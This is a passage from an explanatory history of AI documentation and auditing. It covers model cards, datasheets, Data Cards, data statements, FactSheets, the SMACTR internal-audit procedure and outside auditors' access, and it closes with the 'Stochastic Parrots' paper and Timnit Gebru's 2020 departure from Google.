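To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments in length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. The average AUC, which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on artificial sentences containing identity terms and hardly changed on ordinary comments. When they added 4,620 random passages instead, the AUC on the artificial sentences fell to 0.946, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. Google's *Fairness matters* describes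 another remedy, an open dataset of positive statements by LGBTIQ+ people about themselves, which developers could use for training.

The model card compares version 1 of Perspective's classifier with version 5, the latest at the time, on artificial sentences that include combinations of identity terms. Version 1 did badly on several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Jigsaw trained version 5 with methods to reduce this bias, and it performed much more evenly across the words. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release. They also suggested that if cards were a routine part of launches, teams like Jigsaw's might find such biases earlier. That is plausible because the test sentences are easy to make, but someone would still have had to think of testing those words before users complained.

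The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that the artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. Jigsaw was correcting the same kind of error the test measures, so the classifier may have improved less on words nobody had listed.

Jigsaw chose identity terms as the factor to test, but researchers soon found a different kind of bias. VentureBeat reports that a 2019 University of Washington study found Perspective more likely to label tweets offensive if they were in "Black-aligned English". A comment can be in that dialect without naming any group, so even a perfect result on the card's test would not have ruled out this bias. Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

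### Datasheets

Because the toxicity errors came from the training comments, a careful description of those comments might have revealed the problem before anyone trained a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard form for such descriptions. The name comes from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

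Credit for datasheets belongs mainly to Microsoft and universities. "Datasheets for Datasets" first appeared as a draft on March 23, 2018, about six months before Gebru joined Google. The 2020 version lists her affiliation as Google, but she and two of her co-authors had done much of the research at Microsoft, and the other four were affiliated with Microsoft Research. The paper also lists affiliations with Georgia Tech, Cornell, the University of Maryland and the AI Now Institute.

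A datasheet follows a dataset through seven stages.

| Stage | Examples of what the creators explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset and who paid for it |
| Composition | What it contains, which groups appear in it and whether it identifies individuals |
| Collection | How they got the data, what they paid workers and whether people consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
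| Uses | What people have used it for and which tasks it doesn't suit |
| Distribution | Who can obtain it and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and whether old versions will remain available |

Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and to answer each group when they reached the stage it covers, so that the questions would influence how they built the dataset. For example, someone who knows in advance that they will have to explain how they got consent can still ask for it. Gebru and colleagues also opposed filling in datasheets automatically, because creators would then skip the reflection that the questions are supposed to prompt.

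Gebru and colleagues revised the datasheet after trials with product teams at two large US technology companies. Teams tended to avoid answering the first draft's section on legal and ethical considerations, so the researchers spread its questions over the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead, so that engineers wouldn't have to make legal judgments. After seeing how teams answered, they reworded questions to discourage a plain yes or no.

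"Datasheets for Datasets" applies its questions to Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face-recognition dataset that researchers, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published in 2007. The dataset has 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, taken from online news. According to the datasheet, 77.5% of the people are male and 83.5% are white. These figures come from a later study because the original release had none. Given these proportions, a system could score well on the dataset overall and still recognise Black women poorly.

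This datasheet also shows how much information is lost when people write one years after the dataset was created. Gebru and colleagues picked the dataset partly for its exemplary documentation, but they could only answer "unknown" when asked whether there was an ethical review and whether the people in the pictures were notified. Some of their answers are also thin. When asked whether anything about the dataset could lead to unfair treatment or other harm, they replied that the risk was minimal because the data were already public. That answer addresses privacy but not the skew towards white men, although the datasheet mentions sources of bias elsewhere.

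### Google's Data Cards

Google later developed a lighter format for its own datasets. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes two years of work with 12 teams at a large technology company, evidently Google, where all three authors worked. The teams produced 22 cards. Zaldivar had also co-written the model card paper.

A Data Card template covers 31 themes, from funding to labelling, and asks about them at three levels of detail. Pushkarna and colleagues illustrate this with sensitive personal characteristics:

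- A "telescope" question asks whether the dataset contains any, and which.
- A "periscope" question asks whether the creators collected each one on purpose or whether users could infer it from other data.
- A "microscope" question asks why the creators included them and how that might affect the use of the dataset.

The broad telescope questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Teams struggled most with the microscope questions, because they had to put into words what they knew but had never written down. But those answers helped people assess risks and plan what to do about them.

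One team labelled 100,000 boxes around people in 30,000 images for fairness research. The dataset's Data Card showed that nearly 40% of the labels for perceived age were "unknown", and internal reviewers couldn't tell whether this was acceptable. The discussion that followed showed that many of the people were too small to judge, since 30% of the boxes took up less than 1% of the image. The team then added a section on box sizes to the card. Another team spent about 20 hours documenting a set of biographies for testing translation. Writing the card led the team to reconsider how it had chosen the biographies and to settle on a definition of perceived gender based on words in the text.

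Pushkarna and colleagues report that teams often copied the finished card of a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which produced identical but inaccurate answers and spread errors from card to card. Teams also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure of an answer, so readers couldn't tell whether the question didn't apply or the team was unsure. Both teams in the case studies wrote their cards after finishing the dataset, which made the task feel like much more work.

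The company tried having two reviewers check each new card, but the reviewers didn't know the dataset, and their comments were often too speculative to act on. They did better with a rubric on which they rated the card on five dimensions, such as accountability and usefulness, gave evidence for each rating and proposed improvements. Pushkarna and colleagues still conclude that a card's quality depends on how rigorous and knowledgeable its writers are. They didn't measure how accurate the cards were or whether readers made better decisions, so the evidence of benefit is mostly anecdotal.

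### Other formats from 2018

Several other groups proposed documentation formats in the same year, which suggests that the idea did not depend on one team.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) focuses on collections of speech and text. A data statement records details such as the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of the speakers and of the annotators, whose backgrounds affect how they interpret what they label. The full statement goes with the dataset, and every paper that uses the dataset includes a summary of 60 to 100 words. Bender and Friedman estimated that writing a statement takes two to three hours once the information is at hand.

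"Data Statements for Natural Language Processing" explains the purpose of a data statement with an invented case. A hospital in the American Midwest builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system performs badly there because the component that identifies a tweet's language was trained on edited British and American English, so it discards most of the local tweets as "not English". A data statement for that component would have let the hospital in Abuja notice the mismatch before relying on the system.

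Bender and Friedman also imagined how their proposal could go wrong. In their scenario, a professional association makes data statements compulsory, and some researchers stop creating datasets because it's easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. Google's teams later copied each other's Data Cards in a similar way, although no professional body required the cards. Bender and Friedman have since revised the format with McMillan-Major to encourage more people to use it.

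Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, proposed using software to produce much of a dataset's documentation. Their label has seven modules, of which only the one for basic facts about the dataset is compulsory. Other modules calculate statistics or compare the data with an outside source. They tested the label on records of payments by drug and device companies to US doctors and teaching hospitals. A comparison with the 2010 census showed slightly higher payments in areas with more white residents. Unlike written questions, the label can reveal such a connection without anyone suspecting it in advance. But the prototype handled only small tables, the comparison depends on the quality of the outside data, and software can't determine whether people consented.

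Unlike food labels, none of the AI formats was required by law or came with reference values. Holland and colleagues cite a survey in which about a third of US shoppers had stopped buying a food because of its label. But Congress had made those labels compulsory in 1990, in a standard format with recommended daily values for comparison. Writers of model cards had to decide for themselves which groups to test and how large a gap was too large.

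*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM, proposes documenting whole AI services. A speech translation service may combine several models, and the combined system can be unsafe even if each component is safe. A FactSheet covers purpose, performance, safety (including fairness), security and lineage, meaning the history of the service's data and versions. The supplier can add test results later but can't remove any, and has to issue a new version of the sheet whenever the service changes. A supplier therefore couldn't quietly replace an unflattering result, whereas nothing in the model card proposal prevents this.

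| Format | What it describes | Where most of its authors worked | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Any dataset | Microsoft and universities | Detailed written answers, deliberately not automated |
| Nutrition label | A table of data | MIT and Harvard | Statistics that software partly generates |
| FactSheet | A complete AI service | IBM | Security, and a permanent record of versions |
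| Data statement | Speech or text data | University of Washington | Backgrounds of speakers and annotators |
| Model card | A trained model | Google | Test results by group |
| Data Card | Any dataset | Google | Questions at three levels of detail |

The formats are largely compatible, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested attaching one of the other formats to a model card to describe the model's data. A thorough company could therefore end up with several documents for one product. Gebru and colleagues expected developers to write datasheets only if these fitted into their existing routines, which would sometimes mean documenting less.

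### Cards that nobody checks

Mitchell and colleagues left a great deal to the developer's discretion. Under their template, developers may be unable to provide information on the training data, for example because it is proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement. They should then give at least basic details about how groups are distributed in the data, but they don't have to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques.

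The toxicity card does not meet even this minimum. It describes the training data as proprietary, names Wikipedia and the *New York Times* among the sources, and defines "toxic", but it omits how often the identity terms occurred in toxic and harmless comments. An imbalance between the two had caused the errors. Dixon and colleagues could count the words in their experiment because they used public Wikipedia comments. An outsider with only the card could learn that version 1 had a problem with "gay" but couldn't determine the cause.

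"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also says that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators. It considers it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards strictly enough to prevent developers from misleading readers, on purpose or by accident. It therefore recommends other safeguards alongside cards, including third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better ways for users to report problems. Gebru and colleagues likewise say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

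The smile detector card's explanation of the false discovery rate better fits the false positive rate, and a reader who relied on it would misunderstand the main finding about older men.

If nobody checks a model card, a developer may gain by leaving out the groups on which the model does badly. A company that tests 24 groups will probably find poor results for a few, and if it reports them, its card will look worse than that of a competitor who reports one overall score. Arnold and colleagues hoped that FactSheets would prevent a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and sellers of good products have trouble getting a fair price. FactSheets can do that only if buyers can trust them.

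For this reason, Arnold and colleagues argued that suppliers should not choose their own measures and test conditions. They hoped that precise common standards would let customers repeat the tests and make mandatory outside testing unnecessary for most services. They expected third-party certification mainly where the stakes are highest, and compared this with the rules for children's products in the United States, where a manufacturer's own declaration is not enough.

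Without such checks, a company can also present the card itself as a safeguard. When Fortune (2019) asked about racial bias in Perspective, Jigsaw pointed to a technique for reducing bias in training that, in Fortune's paraphrase, "involves so-called model cards". A card doesn't make a model less biased, though it can record a measurement of bias that may lead the developer to retrain the model, as Jigsaw did between versions 1 and 5.

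Outsiders can check some cards more easily than others. Perspective was open to outside developers and the artificial test sentences were public, so other researchers could run similar tests. If a company keeps both its model and its test set private, readers have to trust the results it reports. To make cards more useful to auditors, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding one card for the intended application and another for how the system operates after launch, and linking the entries to the relevant rules.

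Mitchell and colleagues meant a model card to accompany a model only after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits of release outweighed the foreseeable risks, but they did not specify who should carry out that review or how.

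## Auditing a system inside the company before launch

A company that publishes model cards still has to decide who will review a system before release, and how. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for this review, named SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Mitchell and Gebru. The ninth, Raji, who shares first authorship with Andrew Smart, was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google.

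### The accountability gap

Raji and colleagues write that developers find it hard to foresee the harm their own system might do. Jigsaw, for example, learned of the bias in its toxicity classifier from users. They also write that once people are using a system, it can be difficult or impossible to trace a problem back to its source. Many employees each make a decision that is sensible on its own, such as which dataset to use, and nobody checks how the decisions combine.

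Ordinary quality testing doesn't necessarily help, because it asks whether a product works. A power plant can supply electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings.

Outsiders had already audited AI systems with some success, most famously in *Gender Shades*. But they usually did so after launch, when the system had already harmed people. They could also study only its outputs, because companies often treat training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets. An employee can read the design documents, interview the engineers and ask for changes before the product is finished. Raji and colleagues therefore wanted a dedicated team of employees to carry out the audit during development.

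Because the industry had no agreed standards, these auditors would measure the system against the company's own AI principles. At least 63 initiatives had published such principles by then, and critics complained that they were vague and unenforced. SMACTR is partly an attempt to put them into practice. Raji and colleagues expected auditing to be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and thought developers needed to be slowed down as AI moved into higher-stakes uses.

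### Tools from aerospace and medicine

Raji and colleagues took failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) from aerospace. Engineers using it list the ways a design could fail, work out the cause and effect of each, and rank the failures so they can deal with the worst first. Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the method to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products.

Many versions of FMEA rank failures by giving each one three scores and multiplying them. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* does this for an AI system that helps clinicians make decisions. Three of its entries show how the ranking works.

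| Failure | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The model is not robust and makes a faulty prediction | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| A person misinterprets the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |

Without the detection score, human error would rank above the faulty prediction, with 30 points against 24. The risk chart in SMACTR has no such score and sorts risks into high, mid and low using only likelihood and severity. This seems a weakness for an audit that looks for unfair treatment, because bias against a small group can easily go unnoticed.

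The scores also depend on judgment. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), who adapted SMACTR for healthcare in *The medical algorithmic audit*, warn that an FMEA may be incomplete and hard to reproduce. They value it as a way to make people think through possible failures rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

The other main practice that Raji and colleagues borrow is the design history file. US federal law requires makers of medical devices to control and document their design process. For each device, they keep a file of the requirements, reviews, tests and changes, along with a hazard analysis that they update as new risks emerge. The controls vary in strictness with the device's intended use, and a tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class while a deep brain implant is in the highest. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm could be used to identify cats or tumours, with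 very different risks. A design history file for an algorithm would let someone reconstruct the key decisions after a failure, which addresses the second part of the accountability gap.

These tools suit aircraft and medical devices better than AI, partly because makers of those products usually write down detailed requirements and check the design against them. AI teams work in quick cycles and may never write their requirements down. A change to one part of the training data can also affect everything the model does, so engineers can't always isolate the cause of a fault.

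### The five stages

In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors its requirements document and a statement of the principles it intends to follow. The auditors look at similar products but have little contact with the system itself. They write an ethical review of who the system is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment of how it might change people's health, communities or rights and how severe the harm could be. Raji and colleagues wanted independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The stage ends with a list of possible harms to investigate.

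In the mapping stage, the auditors establish how the company is building the system and who is responsible for what. They list the people involved, review the records of earlier versions and interview engineers and product staff. They pay particular attention to what the team's measurements leave out. For example, engineers who accept more false positives to reduce false negatives have made a value judgment, perhaps without discussing it. The auditors also start the FMEA, which they use to decide which failures to test first.

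During artifact collection, the auditors write a checklist of the documents that development should have produced. The product team supplies these documents, which ideally include model cards and datasheets. If a document is missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write it, or they can write it themselves. They use the checklist to decide whether the audit is ready to continue.

In the testing stage, the auditors use inputs designed to provoke the failures they have identified. They estimate each failure's likelihood from how often it occurs in these tests, and its severity from the earlier assessment and interviews. They then produce the risk chart, which shows the company principles the system is most likely to violate.

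During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and update the FMEA. They and the engineers then write a plan to reduce the risks. All the documents go into the design history file, which the auditors condense into a summary report. The company's leaders can then launch the product, require changes or abandon it, and SMACTR gives the auditors no veto over that decision.

### A photo booth and a child-abuse screening tool

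Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy, Company X, and two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The other wants a tool that screens for possible child abuse, similar to tools some public agencies have used.

| Stage | Photo booth | Child-abuse screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | An error would annoy or exclude a customer | An error could lead to a child's death or separate a family |
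| Mapping | The booth may fail autistic people, or people from cultures with other norms about smiling | False positives overwhelm staff and may break up families, and false negatives leave children in danger |
| Artifact collection | The auditors study the smile detector's model card and a datasheet for CelebA, its training data | No example given |
| Testing | Pictures chosen to confuse the detector show that it works less well for some groups | The auditors try varied profiles to see whether the tool has learned biases about race or social class |
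| Reflection | Launch after changes | Pause the project, or possibly cancel it |

The changes to the photo booth include training a new version of the detector on more diverse faces. Other changes don't involve the model. The automatic trigger would be off by default, customers would have to agree before the booth used it, and a notice would explain how the company stores pictures of faces. Turning the trigger off by default is probably the most useful of these, because a customer whose smile the detector misses could presumably still take a picture the usual way. A developer who looked only at error rates might not have thought of this change.

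Company X's decision on the screening tool is based instead on doubts about whether anyone should use an algorithm for this purpose, and whether the team could carry out all the safeguards that such a dangerous use requires. No particular error rate rules the tool out. The example doesn't consider how often social workers make the same mistakes without the tool, which a real company would need to know before deciding that cancellation was safer.

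The photo booth example also contains an error. Raji and colleagues state that 14.2% of the people in CelebA have lighter skin and 85.8% have darker skin, citing *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), but the table there has the figures the other way round. Merler and colleagues add that the meaning of "lighter" and "darker" varies between the datasets they compare, so the percentages are rough, but most of the other face datasets in the table are also at least 80% lighter. Company X plans to add more pictures of underrepresented groups. In a real audit, an engineer who followed that plan using the swapped figures would add lighter-skinned faces to a dataset that already has too many.

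Raji and colleagues provide filled-in templates for most of the photo booth documents, but not test results, interview transcripts, a design history file or a summary report. The example therefore shows how to organise an audit, but can't show that an audit would find problems the product team would have missed.

### Gaps in the method

SMACTR starts after a company has chosen a system to audit. Raji and colleagues leave that choice to the company and treat it as a separate research topic. They also allow a lighter version of the procedure. A company could therefore audit the photo booth fully and the screening tool briefly or not at all, and still be following SMACTR.

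The procedure doesn't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable either. Suppose the smile detector misses 5% of smiles in one group and 9% in another. The auditors can report the gap and rate its risk, but the engineers will want to know whether 9% is good enough, or 6%. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, such as at most one failure in a billion hours of use for critical aircraft systems. Raji and colleagues hoped that someone would develop similar thresholds for ethical risks. Until then, a company can look at its results first and then choose a threshold that its product meets.

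Auditors who use the company's own principles as their standard also have little basis for objecting to a harm that those principles omit or mention only vaguely.

The most serious problem is probably that the auditors work for the company whose product they are judging. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that audits could become a way for the company to manage its reputation. Their main safeguard is a fixed procedure known to everyone in advance. They cite surveys on tax audits suggesting that companies are more willing to accept the result when auditors follow an established method. This may well help when a product team suspects the auditors of being arbitrary, but it helps much less when executives understand the findings and want to launch anyway. The company also controls the auditors' jobs, and by February 2021 Mitchell and Gebru no longer worked at Google.

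Even an honest internal audit may not convince people outside the company. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that the public and other outsiders don't see internal audits as independent or credible, partly because companies conduct them differently and rarely share the results. Raji and colleagues did not intend internal audits to replace outside checks. They note that in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are only one part of a larger system of controls.

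### Outside auditors and their access

An outside auditor doesn't depend on the company for a salary and can publish an embarrassing result, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. The usual objection is that outsiders can't see enough of the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what auditors miss when they can only send inputs to a system and look at its outputs. They can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they may overlook rare failures. They also can't tell whether a harmless answer comes from the model itself or from a filter that blocks its harmful answers. And if the developer knows the test questions, it can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

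*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes an audit of the social network X by outsiders who had part of its code. They had more access than most outside auditors get, but could not consult the engineers or see undisclosed settings. One result was a list of the points where they could not trace the system any further. They compare this list to what the mapping and artifact collection stages of SMACTR would produce if the company refused to cooperate.

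Companies can choose to give outside auditors more access, which weakens lack of access as an argument for internal audits. Casper and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can examine a model's internal workings and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. With outside-the-box access, they see the documentation, the training data, the code and the results of the company's own tests, which would include most of what SMACTR collects. To protect trade secrets, a company could have auditors work in a secure room, let them run tests on a model without copying it, or bind them by contract.

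However, companies have reasons to resist giving auditors direct access to their systems. Casper and colleagues note that in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. A year earlier, Google employees had argued in the SMACTR paper that auditors who could see only the outputs were at a fundamental disadvantage. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since source code is only one of the things an auditor might want, but the paper favored giving auditors more access than Google's lobbying did.

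Combining internal and external audits would probably work best. Raji and colleagues expected internal auditors to produce documents that outside auditors could use. In financial auditing, a company keeps its own records and controls, and an independent firm then inspects them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies these established auditing practices to AI, and its authors have used their framework for the bias audits that New York City requires of some hiring software. SMACTR doesn't include an outside inspection, so the company can keep the whole design history file to itself unless a law or contract requires disclosure.

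### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence that companies have used SMACTR. Raji and colleagues don't report an audit of a real Google product, and no large AI company appears to have published a complete audit that follows the five stages. Companies rarely publish internal audits of any kind, so some may have used SMACTR privately. Its adoption is therefore harder to measure than that of model cards, since anyone can count the published ones.

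The clearest descendants of SMACTR are in medicine. Liu and colleagues, who worked at universities and hospitals, kept its five stages but focused more on errors that could harm patients and less on the company's principles. They also describe the tasks separately for developers, who can alter the model, and for users such as hospitals, which can't alter it but can change how their staff use it. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu said that health staff could even use the results to withdraw an AI system completely. This gives the audit some force that SMACTR lacks, because a hospital doesn't need the developer's permission to stop using a product.

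The method has had at least one real trial, on a system that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a co-author of the medical framework, led the study, so it isn't independent evidence that others found the framework useful. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) reports that the system's sensitivity, the share of fractures it detected, was lower than before at the threshold chosen in advance. The auditors also identified conditions in which the system failed repeatedly. They found these problems before clinical use, when Raji and colleagues wanted audits to happen.

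*The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) describes a plan for another audit, which it calls a SMACTR process. The audit would examine DERM, a commercial system that University Hospitals Birmingham already used to help sort patients with suspected skin cancer. Clinicians and the developer would work through the five stages together, and the researchers would interview them about whether the process helped to detect safety problems. Those interviews could provide the kind of evidence that SMACTR most needs, but the paper is a protocol and contains no results.

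The paper's influence on standards bodies is harder to establish. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the paper by Raji and colleagues on file as a response to a 2021 request for information, issued while it was preparing its AI Risk Management Framework, but this shows only that somebody submitted it. The playbook that accompanies the framework does recommend similar practices. Its *Govern* chapter suggests that organisations set up AI audit functions, manage testing separately from development, and use impact assessments to help decide whether a system should go ahead. It also describes scoring risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. The *Measure* chapter recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It also recommends defining acceptable limits for performance but, like SMACTR,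 leaves organisations to choose the numbers.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) compares frameworks including SMACTR and NIST's. It rates SMACTR as relatively mature on auditing and finds that NIST's framework doesn't define a method that an auditor could carry out. An organisation could use SMACTR or another procedure to fill that gap.

The two may also resemble each other because both drew on older practices in finance. *Govern* repeatedly cites guidance that the US Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 on how banks should manage the risks of their mathematical models, and Raji and colleagues borrowed from financial auditing. NIST could therefore have arrived at much the same advice without their work.

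## The dismissals of 2020 and 2021 and what became of the team

Google's dispute with Gebru began over a paper about large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contained no new experiments but reviewed research on what can go wrong when developers train ever larger models on ever more text. Gebru wrote it with Mitchell, three other members of the Ethical AI team, the linguist Emily Bender and one of Bender's students. Bender had previously co-written the proposal for data statements.

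### What the paper argued

The models were growing very fast. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Google's Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection of web text can still represent a narrow range of people, because each step of collecting it favours some writers over others. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and the software that collects pages is less likely to find the smaller sites they move to. The developers of Switch-C's training text filtered out every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, mostly about sex, which also removed pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Because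 retraining is expensive, a model may also keep using older wording after a social movement has changed how people talk about a subject.

The proposed remedy came from the team's work on documentation. Bender and colleagues recommended setting a budget for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget would cover. Developers who collect text first and plan to describe it later build up a "documentation debt" and may end up with a dataset too large to describe. Followed strictly, the recommendation would probably have ruled out GPT-3, which was trained on 570 gigabytes of text.

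On energy, the paper relies mainly on estimates by Emma Strubell and colleagues. One procedure, in which software tries out many designs for a model, emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in Sudan and the Maldives, who were threatened by floods and rising seas, to bear the environmental harm of models that mostly served English speakers, when nobody was building similar models for their languages.

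The title compares a language model to a parrot with a random ("stochastic") element. In the paper's view, the model learns from its training text which words are likely to occur together and uses those probabilities to produce text, without access to what the words refer to or what anyone intended by them. Readers still take fluent text to be meaningful, which makes errors harder to notice. Facebook's translation software once turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

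### Which arguments have lasted

The claim about meaning has turned out to be a poor guide to what language models could learn to do. Bender and colleagues wrote that the models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form, and they suspected that the race to build larger ones was a detour. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it published a computer-checkable version of the proof. The paper's description of a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" words doesn't fit a system that can prove such a conjecture.

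A narrower version of the claim is still defensible. The paper defines a language model as a system trained to predict text, but developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the models' abilities don't come from predicting text alone. Whether such a model understands anything is partly a philosophical question, which its test results don't settle.

The arguments about data have held up better. Training sets have grown far beyond GPT-3's, and the developers of the leading models publish little about what is in them. Vladimirova and colleagues still found stereotypes in the small model they tested in 2026. Bender and colleagues also warned of two practical problems that remain. People can extract personal information from a model, and text written by models ends up in the training data of later ones.

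The energy argument has had mixed success. The 284-tonne figure was never typical of model training. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives Strubell's estimate for training a version of BERT once as 1,438 pounds, less than a four-hundredth as much, though developers usually train a model many times. But Bender and colleagues pointed out that running a model for its users might eventually use more energy than training it, which matters much more now that so many people use chatbots.

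### The order to retract the paper

In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. Gebru wrote to Bender that month, and they decided to write the paper together. Google's managers knew about the paper early on. When Gebru described the draft to Dean, he replied that he would "definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite.

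Vice reports that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and got approval the next day. In late November, Megan Kacholia, the vice president Bengio reported to, called Gebru to a video meeting with about two hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving.

Kacholia gave Bengio a list of the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the anonymous reviewers complained that the paper treated topics "casually" and was too bleak. They also claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

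On December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team.

The second email went to a mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full text. In it, Gebru accused the company of silencing marginalised people, advised colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because they made no difference, and suggested looking for ways to apply pressure from outside.

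Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed. Kacholia added that parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru learned of her supposed resignation from a member of her team.

### Where the accounts differ

| Point in dispute | Google's account | The researchers' account |
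|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The authors gave one day's notice instead of two weeks, and submitted the paper without waiting for feedback | A reviewer approved the paper, and Google often approves papers at or after the deadline |
| Quality | The paper ignored newer research on saving energy and reducing bias | The paper had 128 references, covered some of this research and could have been revised |
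| Gebru's departure | Gebru resigned | Google fired her |
| Mitchell's departure | Mitchell removed confidential documents and colleagues' private data | Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity |

The two accounts of the review are mostly compatible, since both leave about a day between submission and approval. Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of activist employees, published figures suggesting that Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule, with most approvals coming just before the deadline and 41% coming after it. If these figures are right, Gebru's timing was ordinary.

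Dean's complaint about missing research is weaker. MIT Technology Review, which saw the draft, found that it mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and to measure their bias but argued that these were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Authors can usually add missing references, and Bender said she was open to suggestions. The conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*.

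Gebru's departure looks more like a dismissal than the acceptance of a resignation. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes her summary of the offer, that if Google refused her conditions she could "work on a last date". She had said she would leave but not when. Google chose the date and cited her conduct as a reason for bringing it forward. Vice adds that under California law, an employer who immediately dismisses someone who has given a date for leaving has fired them. That rule may not fit exactly, because Gebru hadn't given a date.

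It is also unclear who wanted the paper stopped. One employee who knew Google's review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival responsible-AI groups thought the team was intruding on their work. The paper may have prompted Gebru's dismissal without being the only cause. She had already clashed with managers over the treatment of women and a harassment complaint, and some colleagues found her confrontational. Google said managers had shared so little of the feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company.

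By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The remaining members of the team asked for Gebru's reinstatement and an apology. They also wanted Kacholia removed from their chain of command, according to *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020).

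### Mitchell's dismissal

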